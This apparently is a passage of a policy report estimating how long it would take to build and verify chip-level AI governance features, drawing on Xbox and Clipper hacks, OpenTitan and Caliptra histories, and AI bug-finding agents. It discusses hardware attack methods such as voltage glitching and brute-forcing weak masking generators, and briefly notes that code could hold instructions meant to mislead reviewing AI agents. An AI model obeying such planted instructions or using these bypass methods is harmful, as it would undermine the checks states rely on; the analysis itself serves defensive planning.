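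So far the attack works only on the 2013 model. *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, an account of the talk on The CyberSec Guru, an anonymous blog, says that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect voltage disturbances. A commenter in the forum discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* adds that these circuits were not fully debugged in time for the early consoles. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) confirms that the later Xbox One X has such protection, but the explanation for why the 2013 model lacked it comes only from the forum comment.

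If the comment is right, this is the clearest case in which more time would have helped. The designers had anticipated the attack and built a defence, but they launched the console before the defence was ready. A few more months of debugging might have protected the first consoles too. Microsoft could tolerate the gap because the console had long been out of production when the attack appeared. A verifying state could not ignore the same gap in an accelerator's first production run, because those chips might be training the largest models.

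Twelve years also overstates how hard the boot ROM was to break. According to the CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen began in early 2024, had never carried out this kind of attack before, and used AI to build software models of the chip. The successful attack therefore took one newcomer about two years. Others in the forum discussion point out that hackers had little reason to try, because most of the games also ran on PCs and Microsoft let people run their own software in a developer mode. Removing the motive may have been a good defence in itself, but it would not work for an accelerator, whose owner may want to do what the feature forbids.

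### How much of this was due to haste

| Control | Pressure on the designers | Review before launch | Time until someone found the flaw | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | AT&T's phone was already announced | 37 days, mostly on the cipher | One year | Probably, if reviewers had examined the access field |
| Mining limiter | Card shortage; schedule unknown | Unknown | Less than a year for the driver | A few minutes' test for the driver, doubtful for the bypasses |
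| First Xbox | Very tight timetable and late change of processor | Few people saw the code, in Steil's view | Unknown | Yes, though minutes would have been enough for two flaws |
| Repaired Xbox | Hackers had already broken the first version | Apparently little | Two weeks to extract the ROM | Yes, probably a few weeks |
| Xbox One | Launch in 2013 | Extensive, by most accounts | 12 years | Probably, to finish the voltage detectors |

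The table's apparent link between haste and failure rests on a poor sample. These cases are included because someone broke the control and wrote about it. Rushed chips that nobody attacked are missing, as are flaws that a government found and kept secret.

Without a comparison group, even a long list of rushed chips that failed would be weak evidence that rushing causes flaws. In Siemens' 2024 survey, 75% of chip projects were behind schedule, so three-quarters of flawed chips would come from late projects even if lateness had no effect on security. A complicated design can also cause both lateness and flaws.

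Products that weren't rushed have had serious flaws too, such as the weak RSA keys and the signature leak in Infineon's certified chips. Another year of the same evaluations would probably not have revealed either flaw, because outsiders found them using different methods.

Haste is a plausible cause of some of these flaws. The best evidence is the repaired Xbox and the Xbox One's unfinished detectors. Haste is a poor explanation for the other flaws, because Clipper's designers say they chose the short checksum knowingly, and a few minutes of testing would have caught the flaw in Nvidia's driver.

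A vendor under pressure should therefore make keeping the short tests its first priority. Whenever it changes a processor, cipher or driver, engineers should confirm again that the chip blocks what it is supposed to block, however late the project is. Extra months are more useful for work that can't be sped up, such as debugging a physical defence on real chips, and for letting new reviewers try methods the first ones did not.

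Regulators could also collect better evidence than these few stories. They could require each vendor to record the planned and actual length of every test, including any it skipped, and then compare those records with the flaws found later. This would take years to teach them much, and it would miss unreported flaws, but regulators could at least see whether chips with shortened tests did worse than the others.

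## How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took

Most chipmakers keep their test records private, but the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish many of theirs. Both are roots of trust rather than governance features, but a governance feature would rely on a root of trust, so their histories are the best public guide to how long a new governance feature might take.

### OpenTitan's route to a Chromebook

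Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf security chips in 2009. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own design because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). It started OpenTitan with lowRISC and other partners in 2018. The dates below come from OpenTitan's timeline.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
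|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Work begins | |
| November 2019 | Public announcement | One to two years |
| June 2023 | RTL freeze for the first chip | 43 months |
| February 2024 | Validated engineering samples | 8 months |
| February 2025 | Fabrication of the production version begins | 12 months |
| March 2026 | Chromebooks with the chip are on sale | 13 months |

The chip therefore took 33 months to get from RTL freeze to customers, after about five years of design.

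The date of OpenTitan's first tape-out is uncertain. OpenTitan's timeline lists it in November 2023, but lowRISC's June announcement of the RTL freeze "for the Earl Grey discrete, the first OpenTitan chip tapeout" sounds as if both happened together (Earl Grey is the name of the design). The November date leaves only three months to make and validate the chips, which is very fast, so it may mark a later step than sending the design to the factory. The eight months from freeze to validated samples is a safer figure to plan with.

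Later dates slipped. In February 2025 Google expected the chip to be in Chromebooks that year and in data centres shortly afterwards. *OpenTitan shipping in production* (Google, 2026) announced the Chromebooks on 4 March 2026 and said Google expected the data-centre deployment later that year. By early December Google had apparently not announced that deployment. Google (2024) describes the company's server security and links OpenTitan to the Titan chips that protect its machines. But it dates from September 2024, before the factory had started on production OpenTitan chips, so it can't show that those chips are in Google's servers.

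OpenTitan had 2,500 commits (recorded changes to the code) at its public launch, about 20,000 at the freeze and 29,200 by March 2026, so nearly a third of the changes came after the freeze. Some of those were for software, or for Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan that goes inside larger chips, but a project clearly can't release most of its engineers at the freeze.

### What the first tape-out left undone

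OpenTitan's release notes of 29 June 2023 describe a design good enough for engineering samples but not yet good enough to sell. Only 14 of its 35 blocks had reached the project's final design stage. The other 21 were at an intermediate stage that the project had defined just for this release.

Two blocks went ahead under waivers, which let them miss the usual verification standard. The debug module passed only 72% of its tests and had 81.52% test coverage, below the 90% standard for coverage. The USB block passed 48.79% of its tests and had 76.36% coverage. A third block, for a simple connection called I2C, needed a waiver in May because tests covered only about half of its control logic. It no longer needed one by the end of June, so a few more weeks of work could make a real difference.

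The project also had not finished checking signals that pass between circuits running on different clocks. Such a signal can change just as the receiving circuit reads it, and the circuit may then store the wrong value. Software that searches the design for unsafe crossings found no errors a few days before the May release, but last-minute changes to one block then produced 67. In May the project planned to clear them by the June release. According to the June notes, limits on staff and tools prevented this, but the project had extended a different kind of crossing test from 24 to 39 of its 43 test environments.

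The notes also list faults that the project left for software to work around. After deep sleep, for example, the I2C block might hold unexpected data, and the circuit that monitors analogue signals could get stuck in a mode that used more power. In one case, according to the notes, engineers had no time to add a circuit that would alert software when data arrived in a buffer, so software had to keep checking the buffer.

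Most of this was a reasonable tradeoff because the samples were for developers, none of the listed faults looks disastrous, and a second tape-out would follow anyway. An accelerator vendor that planned to sell its first silicon would take a much bigger risk with the same waivers, particularly the one for the debug module.

### What the production version fixed

By April 2024 the project had settled the features of the production version, and its release notes for that month list dozens of changes. Several repaired security functions that an ordinary customer would probably never have noticed were faulty:

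- **Missing alerts:** The block that distributes random numbers did not pass all of its alerts to the alert handler, the circuit that decides how the chip should respond to an error.
- **Weak masking:** The encryption and hashing circuits disguise their secrets with random values, called masks, so that power measurements reveal less. The generators that made these masks were simple enough that an attacker might have found their internal state by trying every possibility. The project replaced them with a stream cipher called Bivium.
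- **Ambiguous signals:** Some circuits could misread a damaged version of the signal that asks them to open a chip for analysis. They now treat anything except a clear "on" as "off", which makes the signal harder to forge by disturbing the chip.
- **A clock-crossing bug:** The life-cycle controller had a fault in its connection to the hashing circuit, which it uses to check tokens. This is the type of fault that the unfinished search looks for, though the notes don't say whether finishing it would have found this one.
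- **Chips that nobody could scrap:** A chip that had used up its permitted changes of state could not move to the scrap state.

The masking flaw is the hardest of these to find by testing, because the chip would still encrypt everything correctly and pass functional tests. The old design used several small generators, called linear-feedback shift registers. Two 32-bit registers, for example, would together have 2<sup>64</sup> possible states, far too many for most attackers to try. But an attacker who could test each register separately would need at most 2 × 2<sup>32</sup> guesses, about 8.6 billion, which a computer could make in seconds or minutes.

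A vendor that had sold the first version would have needed a respin to fix any of the five. The project found them before volume production because it had budgeted for two versions and kept examining the design while it waited for samples.

In the year between validated samples and production, engineers repaired faults but also shrank circuits, added longer keys and hash values, and made several connections easier to program. Blocks without major changes kept their high verification status, but the project required the others to reach only an early stage of verification by April. If the project followed its stated plan, it spent most of the remaining ten months before fabrication finishing that verification and the security hardening. A team that only repaired faults could probably have moved faster.

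### Caliptra's versions

Caliptra is released as a set of design files that companies build into their own chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it at an Open Compute Project summit in October 2022, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open-source chip design, took on the project that December.

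| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February to April 2024 | Device identity and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster signature checks and bug fixes |
| 2.0 | Freezes planned for October 2024 and February 2025; specification in July 2025 | Signatures that resist quantum computers, and more of the parts around the core |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange and key management for storage drives |
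| 2.2 | In progress in August 2026 | USB start-up and wider testing of individual blocks |

Caliptra 1.0 has three dates because the project finished its parts at different times. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* gives February 2024, the specification is from March, and Shah (2024), in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, reported its completion in late April. For version 2.0, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) scheduled a first RTL freeze for October 2024 and a second, after verification, for February 2025, with firmware to finish slightly later. The roadmap put the release in April 2025, and the CHIPS Alliance (2024) specification lists its 2.0 revision in July. A law requiring "Caliptra 2.0" by a certain date would have to specify which of these milestones counts.

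Caliptra took about a year and a half to go from announcement to version 1.0, while OpenTitan took 43 months to go from announcement to freeze. But the companies behind Caliptra must have done some of the design before they announced it, and they had less to build. Caliptra 1.0 left the fuses and noise source to others, used an existing open-source processor, and borrowed several circuits from OpenTitan, according to CHIPS Alliance's *New open source IP tools and verification flows for Caliptra 2.0* (2024).

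### Which chips contain Caliptra

In April 2024, Shah reported that the first chips with Caliptra would reach the market in 2026. Six months later, CHIPS Alliance congratulated AMD and two smaller companies, ASPEED and Axiado, on integrating version 1.x into their products. A vendor can finish integrating a block long before it ships the chip, so those products may not have been on sale yet.

The best-documented example is ASPEED's AST2700, a chip that lets administrators manage a server remotely. ASPEED's *Server Management* says the chip includes Caliptra. In June 2024, ASPEED (2024) reported that customers had received samples early that year and forecast mass production in 2025. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, later photographed the chip on a server module and was surprised to see it so soon. The AST2700 had therefore reached server makers, but these sources don't confirm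 how many are in use. In May 2026, Lattice (2026) described another ASPEED management chip, the AST1840, with security based on Caliptra.

There is much less evidence of Caliptra in AI accelerators, and there seems to be no public confirmation that any accelerator on sale contains it. After version 2.1 came out, ABI Research wrote that no vendor had announced individual product lines with Caliptra. That overlooked the AST2700, but it fits the lack of announcements about large processors. ABI Research also notes that Nvidia, although a founder of the project, has its own proprietary root of trust for each chip family.

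If the first AST2700 samples contained Caliptra, ASPEED must have started work with an unfinished version, because customers had the samples at about the time the Caliptra project finished version 1.0. Starting early saves months, and chip companies often do it. But NCC Group found a serious boot ROM flaw when it reviewed version 0.9, and it did not finish confirming the repairs until October 2023 (NCC Group, 2023). A chip taped out that summer could have had the flaw permanently in its ROM. Nothing suggests that this happened to ASPEED, but a vendor in a hurry should check the dates of the reviews as well as the version number.

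### Why a reused block still needs work

CHIPS Alliance wants companies to adopt Caliptra's code without changing it, but its specification excludes the work of turning that code into a physical part of each chip. The company building the chip also supplies the memory, fuses and noise source. All three differ between manufacturing processes, so the company has to test the random numbers and fuses again on its own silicon. Fraunhofer's physical tests of OpenTitan wouldn't show whether the same RTL leaks keys in a different chip.

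The designers also have to choose the right settings. For example, under the CHIPS Alliance integration guide, they decide which other parts of the chip may access Caliptra's fuse settings. The guide reserves one identification number for Caliptra and tells designers never to assign it to anything else. As with Caliptra's debug levels, a review of the published code alone would miss a mistake in these choices.

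Hardware and firmware versions also have to be compatible. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists separate version numbers for the RTL, the boot ROM and the firmware that runs after it. It specifies version 2.0.2 or later of the 2.0 RTL, because earlier ones don't meet the boot ROM's requirements. A company that rushed to tape out with version 2.0.0 might have needed a respin. Firmware compatibility is less strict, since version 1.2 runs on hardware from 1.0 onwards, although some of its functions need the newer boot ROM.

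Caliptra 2.0 takes over some of this work. It adds a fuse controller and a life-cycle controller, both adapted from OpenTitan's (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and a second small processor for firmware specific to each chip. A licence check could run on that processor, but the chip's designers would have to write and test it. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* still includes instructions for laying out the fuses, starting the controllers and running the first tests.

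A company may add a substantial block of its own alongside Caliptra. Axiado's chip, for example, has Secure Vault, which handles secure boot, updates and recovery. Caliptra measures Secure Vault's firmware before it runs, so that the chip can report any change. A reviewer of the whole chip would have to examine both blocks and the connection between them.

For versions of OpenTitan inside larger chips, OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes boot ROM changes that suit each chip's route to external storage, and a way to patch the ROM. The factory can install patches during provisioning to fix bugs found before sale, but the designers advise against relying on patches after that. Reviewers of a governance feature would need to confirm that the owner can't use a patch to remove the licence check.

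Each company also has to set up its own provisioning. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos, an OpenTitan partner, announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. OpenTitan counts this as a milestone even though the Earl Grey chip was already in production.

| Work | What a new team can reuse | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | RTL and most of its tests | Connect the block, choose settings and test both |
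| Boot ROM | Reviewed code | Match versions and review any additions |
| Random numbers | Generator and health tests | Choose a noise source and measure it on real chips |
| Keys and fuses | Life-cycle logic and factory procedures | Lay out the fuses, set up the factory and create signing keys |
| Physical attacks | Test tools and knowledge of earlier weaknesses | Test the finished chip |
| Outside audit | Earlier reports | Review the changes and the governance feature itself |

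According to lowRISC, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly places the main burden of complying on the company that builds lowRISC's designs into a commercial product. That company must also report any vulnerability it finds in the design to lowRISC and share its fix. This makes reusing the designs more attractive, because problems found in one company's chip should lead to repairs in the next company's.

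Reuse could, as a rough estimate, replace most of OpenTitan's five years of design with about a year of integration. It would save much less time after tape-out, because manufacturing, bring-up and the customer's own testing take about as long for reused code as for new code. Shah's forecast implied a gap of about two to two and a half years between Caliptra 1.0 and the first products, a little less than OpenTitan's 33 months from freeze to Chromebook.

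### How far the comparison carries

OpenTitan took longer partly because it was first. Its developers had to build the tests, tools and approval procedures that later teams can copy, and Google acknowledges that it expected difficulties for that reason. Openness may also have slowed them, because several companies had to agree on the design, but Google credits working in the open with fast cooperation and with keeping expertise when people changed employers. Google also already had other security chips in use, so it could wait for OpenTitan.

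Agreement might be harder to reach in a treaty programme than in Caliptra. Caliptra's four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so one company can't block the other three. Two rival states would both have to agree, and either might gain from delay.

Neither project had to convince a hostile state that its design was secure or that the factory had made the approved design. OpenTitan's RTL is public, but according to the June 2023 notes, only partners could see the detailed waivers, and the approval reviews were recorded in internal documents. Partners who want the chip to work can accept that. A rival state would want to read the waivers first, since they describe the least-tested parts of the design. Publishing them would take little time, but answering a suspicious reviewer's questions about each one could take months.

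Reuse can also give two states less independence than they expect. Suppose they adopt the flexHEG option with two processors, and one chooses OpenTitan and the other Caliptra. The two designs share fuse and life-cycle logic, so a single old bug might compromise both. The states should list the code their designs share and review it especially carefully.

A team that reuses either design should also resist switching from the version its reviewers have already read, unless a new version fixes a flaw that affects the feature. If a new version adds functions, every block they change has to go through verification again. Google had already begun work on a second generation, with newer quantum-resistant methods, when it announced the first Chromebooks with OpenTitan. Developers were still widening Caliptra's tests of its encryption, hashing and random-number circuits in August 2026, according to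 CHIPS Alliance, more than two years after version 1.0. The team should run improved tests like these on the version it has chosen.

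## Building a schedule and finding what cannot be skipped

OpenTitan took 33 months to go from a frozen design to customers. The schedule below estimates the time from first silicon until two states could rely on a governance feature to stop chips. It assumes an experienced vendor, a self-contained licence block built around a reused root of trust, and a first deployment of 100,000 accelerators. Many of the times come from the tests and programmes described earlier, and the rest are rough estimates. The compressed times assume that extra staff, equipment and AI halve the time needed for most of the work that depends on people.

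| Step | Normal time | Compressed time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up | 2 months | 1 month | Skilled staff |
| Validation, including licence and random-number tests | 4 months | 2 months | Staff, sample chips, and time to explain failures |
| Life test | 6 to 9 weeks, during validation | The same | Physics |
| Laboratory attacks and fixes | 6 months, starting after bring-up | 3 months | Staff and equipment |
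| Firmware audit, fixes and retest | 2 months, after validation | 1 month | Outside reviewers |
| Volume production and provisioning | 4 months | 4 months | The factory |
| Acceptance tests on locked chips | 1 month | 1 month | Test time and both states' inspectors |
| Gradual introduction, from observing to enforcing | 14 months | 6 months | The number of chips in use, and the calendar |
| Each metal-layer respin | 6 months | 4 months | The factory for 2 months, then staff and the life test |
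| Each full respin | 8 months | 6 months | The factory for 4 months, then staff and the life test |

Bring-up, validation and the firmware audit follow one another, so testing takes eight months. The laboratory attacks finish at the same time. A metal-layer respin takes one month to design, two at the factory and three for repeated tests. Inspectors can photograph sample chips during the gradual introduction, so this adds no time to the schedule.

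Auditors need to review the RTL and boot ROM before tape-out, and the two states may need six to 12 months to agree on signing rules, so both jobs have to start long before first silicon.

The next table gives the number of months from first silicon to each milestone. The last column assumes a full respin followed by a metal-layer respin.

| Milestone | No respin | One metal-layer respin | Two respins |
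|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production starts | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Finished chips pass their acceptance tests | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| Failed checks start to slow chips down | 17 | 23 | 31 |
| Failed checks can stop chips | 27 | 33 | 41 |
| The same, with compressed times | 15 | 19 | 25 |

Because most projects need a respin, a vendor should plan on at least 33 months. Even that may be optimistic, because the schedule allows only five months for production and acceptance tests, while OpenTitan took 13 months from the start of production to reach customers.

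The compressed schedule saves the most time by shortening the gradual introduction. If the vendor delivered another 100,000 chips every month and all of them joined the programme, the verifier would collect enough checks in about six months instead of 14, but it might miss faults that appear only once a year.

### Which cuts save any time

Cutting a step saves time only if that step is holding up a later one. The life test runs alongside four months of validation, so dropping the test would not bring the launch forward.

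| What the vendor cuts | Time saved | What the verifying state loses |
|---|---|---|
| Life test | None | Evidence that the feature will survive years of use |
| Licence and random-number tests | None, with enough sample chips | Evidence that the chip refuses forged licences and makes unpredictable keys |
| Laboratory attacks alone | None, because the firmware audit ends at the same time | Evidence about side channels and fault injection |
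| Laboratory attacks and firmware audit | 2 months | Most independent evidence of security |
| Acceptance tests | 1 month | Evidence that the finished chips are locked and match the samples |
| A respin to fix a known flaw | 6 or 8 months | A trustworthy chip, if the flaw is one that firmware can't repair |
| Gradual introduction | Up to 14 months | A measured rate of false lockouts |

The respin is therefore the most tempting step to cut before launch, and one of the most dangerous. A vendor that skips the second tape-out sells chips with the flaws of the first, which in OpenTitan's case included missing alerts and weak protection against power measurements.

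The vendor could also order volume production before testing ends, which would save up to four months if the first version is good enough. If it isn't, the vendor would have a large stock of faulty accelerators and a strong reason to argue for a waiver.

### Auditing a design that keeps changing

Another way to save two months is to audit the firmware while engineers are still validating the chip. Suppose the auditors read the code at a steady pace for eight weeks, while engineers change a random 5% of it every week. By the end, about 18% of the code will have changed since the auditors read it.

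Reading that 18% again would take about a week and a half, so the overlap could still save more than six weeks. But the auditors would also have to look for effects on code that hasn't changed. If an engineer removes a check from one file because it seems redundant, another file that relied on it may become unsafe even though nobody edited it. Overlapping is reasonable only if the design freezes before the audit ends and the auditors have time to study the differences before launch.

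### A simple model of lost review time

The following model is only an illustration. It assumes that reviewers find a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each month. The share still undiscovered after time *t* is

*e*<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>

where *τ* is a constant that depends on the reviewers and the design. After 2*τ*, 14% of the flaws are left. If the vendor cuts the review to *τ*, 37% are left. A design that started with 30 flaws would have 11 instead of four.

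Engineers found half of the POWER8's post-silicon bugs in the first three months. If that pace applied here, *τ* would be roughly 4.3 months, and 2*τ* would be close to the eight months of testing in the normal schedule. The true *τ* is probably longer, because the POWER8 count leaves out bugs that nobody found.

In the model, a team twice as large could do the same review in half the time, but setting an earlier deadline for the same team leaves more flaws behind.

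In this model, even a careful review is unlikely to find every flaw. To be 95% sure that none of the 30 flaws remained, reviewers would need about 6.4*τ*, or more than two years at the POWER8's pace. Designers should assume that some flaws will survive and make as much of the feature replaceable as they can.

Its weakest assumption is that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half are easy, with a *τ* of one month, and half are hard, with a *τ* of two years. Cutting the review from eight months to four would raise the share of flaws left unfound only from 36% to 43%. Almost all remaining flaws would be hard ones, and a few more months of the same work would not find many of them.

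### How published estimates compare

Ansari repeats the CNAS report's estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that a third-party project could deploy flexHEG in two to four years through firmware or retrofitted parts, if those proved easy to integrate.

The table compares these with the schedule above. For a new chip, it adds a year to integrate a reused root of trust and four months to make the first samples. With one metal-layer respin, finished chips would be ready after 35 months. The time to replace older chips comes from Petrie and Aarne.

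| Estimate | Until new chips are ready | Until they replace old ones | Finish if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, from CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, firmware or retrofit | 2 to 4 years | Not needed | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
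| Schedule above, one respin | About 3 years | 5.6 to 6.8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2033 |

FlexHEG's target of large-scale deployment by 2027 falls well before most of these dates. Petrie and Aarne chose it because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers may keep using the same hardware after that. A new chip begun in December 2026 would not be ready until about May 2029, even without a respin. Only firmware or a retrofit already well under way could meet the target.

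Their plan also shows how easily testing can be left out of a schedule. They propose a budget of $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 42 to 92 person-years. They recommend attack tests and outside auditing of the guarantee processor only "if possible", and list attack tests of the complete system as follow-up work. A sceptical state would need all of this work done before relying on the system.

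Skipping a respin saves only six months, less than a tenth of the 5.6 to 6.8 years that the new chips need to replace the old ones. The gradual introduction does not lengthen that period, because it can happen while the old chips are still in use.

A six-month delay matters much more if it makes the feature miss a generation of accelerators. If the next generation came two years later, the feature would arrive two years late. The best protection is to start the feature's design early, so that it is ready when the accelerator's own design freezes.

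Legal deadlines may not allow for this. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version a House committee approved in March would require basic mechanisms within a year of enactment and could leave enhanced ones until about four years after enactment. The bill was still not law in early December. One year is too short for new silicon, but the committee's text would let the Commerce Department accept software, firmware or on-site audits instead.

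### How much time AI can save

The 2026 Siemens survey found that most chip teams already use some AI in verification, but few have integrated it broadly. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that the most common uses were debugging, writing tests and measuring test coverage. The main obstacles were existing tools, poor data and distrust of the results, with cost a lesser concern. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so it doesn't show how many teams use modern agents.

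*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that AI agents can find flaws in roots of trust. It describes a system that gives agents a summary of a project's design and the attacks it should resist. Some agents look for flaws, one tries to refute them, and another writes tests to reproduce those that survive. The researchers ran the system on the firmware and RTL of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open-source set of firmware for server security chips. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs.

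The background knowledge matters because many of these bugs don't cause a crash. In one case, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to send them. The code worked normally, so an agent could recognise the flaw only if it knew who was supposed to send those commands.

MacDonald and colleagues also tested the system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, all fixed after the AI models' training data ended. It found 17 with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Flash agents had found 18, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. In another test, they ran the Flash version five times, and 16 of the 25 issues it reported appeared in only one run. A team should therefore scan its code many times and have people check some of the rejected findings.

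In the simple model above, finding half the flaws is equivalent to three months of review at the POWER8's pace. Further scans would not keep halving the number left, since the scanning model may miss the same kinds of flaw each time. But even one scan before tape-out could find enough to prevent a respin.

AI can also make it safer to audit a changing design. The same system has checked more than 800 proposed code changes across three projects in four months. However, it assumes the code doesn't contain instructions meant to mislead the agents. Two rival states can't assume that, so each should run its own tools and have people read the most important code.

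If AI halved the time people spend on testing, the schedule with one metal-layer respin would fall from 33 months to about 27. Manufacturing and the life test would take as long as before. Avoiding the respin would save as much time as halving the testing. The MJOLNIR agents can point out a missing defence against physical attack, but they don't carry out such attacks, so laboratories would still have to measure real chips.

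AI also helps attackers. MJOLNIR is public, so an accelerator's owner can run it on the same open-source code that the designers checked. The designers can run it first, but that advantage ends at tape-out. A boot ROM checked with 2027 models will have to withstand attackers using 2030 models, and the difference between Flash and Argon gives some idea of what a stronger model can add. Designers should therefore spend at least some of the time AI saves on a more thorough review before tape-out.

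### When a flawed feature is better than a late one

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may reject this whole schedule. Rehman objects that some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines would fall after very powerful AI arrives, and wants officials to act well before those deadlines. Ansari's reason to hurry is that hardware controls are practical partly because so few factories can make advanced chips, and that may change while engineers are still developing the controls.

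A feature also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) argues that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. A smuggler who has to break every chip separately may move fewer chips, or give up.

Suppose a quick feature would be ready in one year and catch half of all violations, while a well-tested one would take four years and catch 95%. If violations happen at a steady rate, the quick feature catches more in total for the first seven years and four months, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks the next five years will be decisive. But if someone publishes an easy bypass for it two years after launch, it stops catching anything, and the well-tested feature passes its total soon after the fifth year.

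The vendor can usually release a simple feature now and keep working on a better one, provided that the simple feature doesn't take engineers away from the better one and officials don't conclude that the simple feature has solved the problem.

The greater danger is that the verifying state will trust the quick feature too much. Suppose inspections alone catch 40% of violations. Officials then add a chip feature that catches 30% and save money by halving the inspections, which now catch 20%. If the two work independently, together they catch 44%. But if the owner has secretly broken the feature, the state catches only 20%. The state would need to be about 83% sure that the feature worked to expect to catch as many violations as before. If it kept all its inspections, it would catch 58% with a working feature and still catch 40% with a broken one.

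A flawed feature is therefore a good choice for export controls, where the state can keep its other checks and repair the feature later. The case for using one is much weaker in a treaty where a state gives up some of its own AI development because it trusts its rival's chips. The case is also weak for any feature that can stop a chip, because of the risk of sabotage.

### A fallback for a programme that is late

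A government that needs something soon should start with chips already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports where each GPU is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool locates GPUs using data from the servers and the delay in their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

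This avoids the wait for new silicon, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two nearby data centres. Beijing would have little reason to trust a tool that an American company runs for American officials.

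Avellar recommends using timed replies to decide where to send inspectors, and estimates that officials could introduce such methods in about a year. Timed replies reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so inspectors need to check those separately. Video tours cost less than visits, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau is short of money and has outdated technology. Avellar therefore suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

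The states can then rely on the chips more as the evidence improves. The times below are measured from the start of the programme and allow for one metal-layer respin.

| Time | What is available | What a state can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Location software on existing chips, with inspections | Choosing which sites to inspect |
| 2 to 4 years | Firmware licences on existing chips | Conditions on exports, where a bypass would be costly but not disastrous |
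| 3 years | New chips that have passed their acceptance tests | Reports that inspectors continue to check |
| 4 years | The same chips, after the gradual introduction | Treaty limits, still with some inspections |

Keys and algorithms should be replaceable from the beginning. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware may need replacing. A second signature algorithm in the boot ROM would reduce that risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every licence specify the oldest firmware version it works with, so that an owner who refuses an update eventually can't renew. With three-month licences, the owner could still put off an urgent repair for up to three months.

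The flexHEG proposal includes a permanently approved baseline version. Petrie and Aarne point out that if this baseline has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the owner's cooperation. A rushed programme should therefore leave the baseline out of the first version and add it once the design has survived laboratory attacks.

The vendor should also plan a second stepping before it has seen the first. It can pay for the masks and reserve factory time in advance, and collect fixes from validation, audits and attacks until then. If customers can't wait, it could sell the first stepping with the feature set only to report. The verifying state would count those chips as ungoverned and inspect them as usual, so the vendor would have no reason to hide their flaws.
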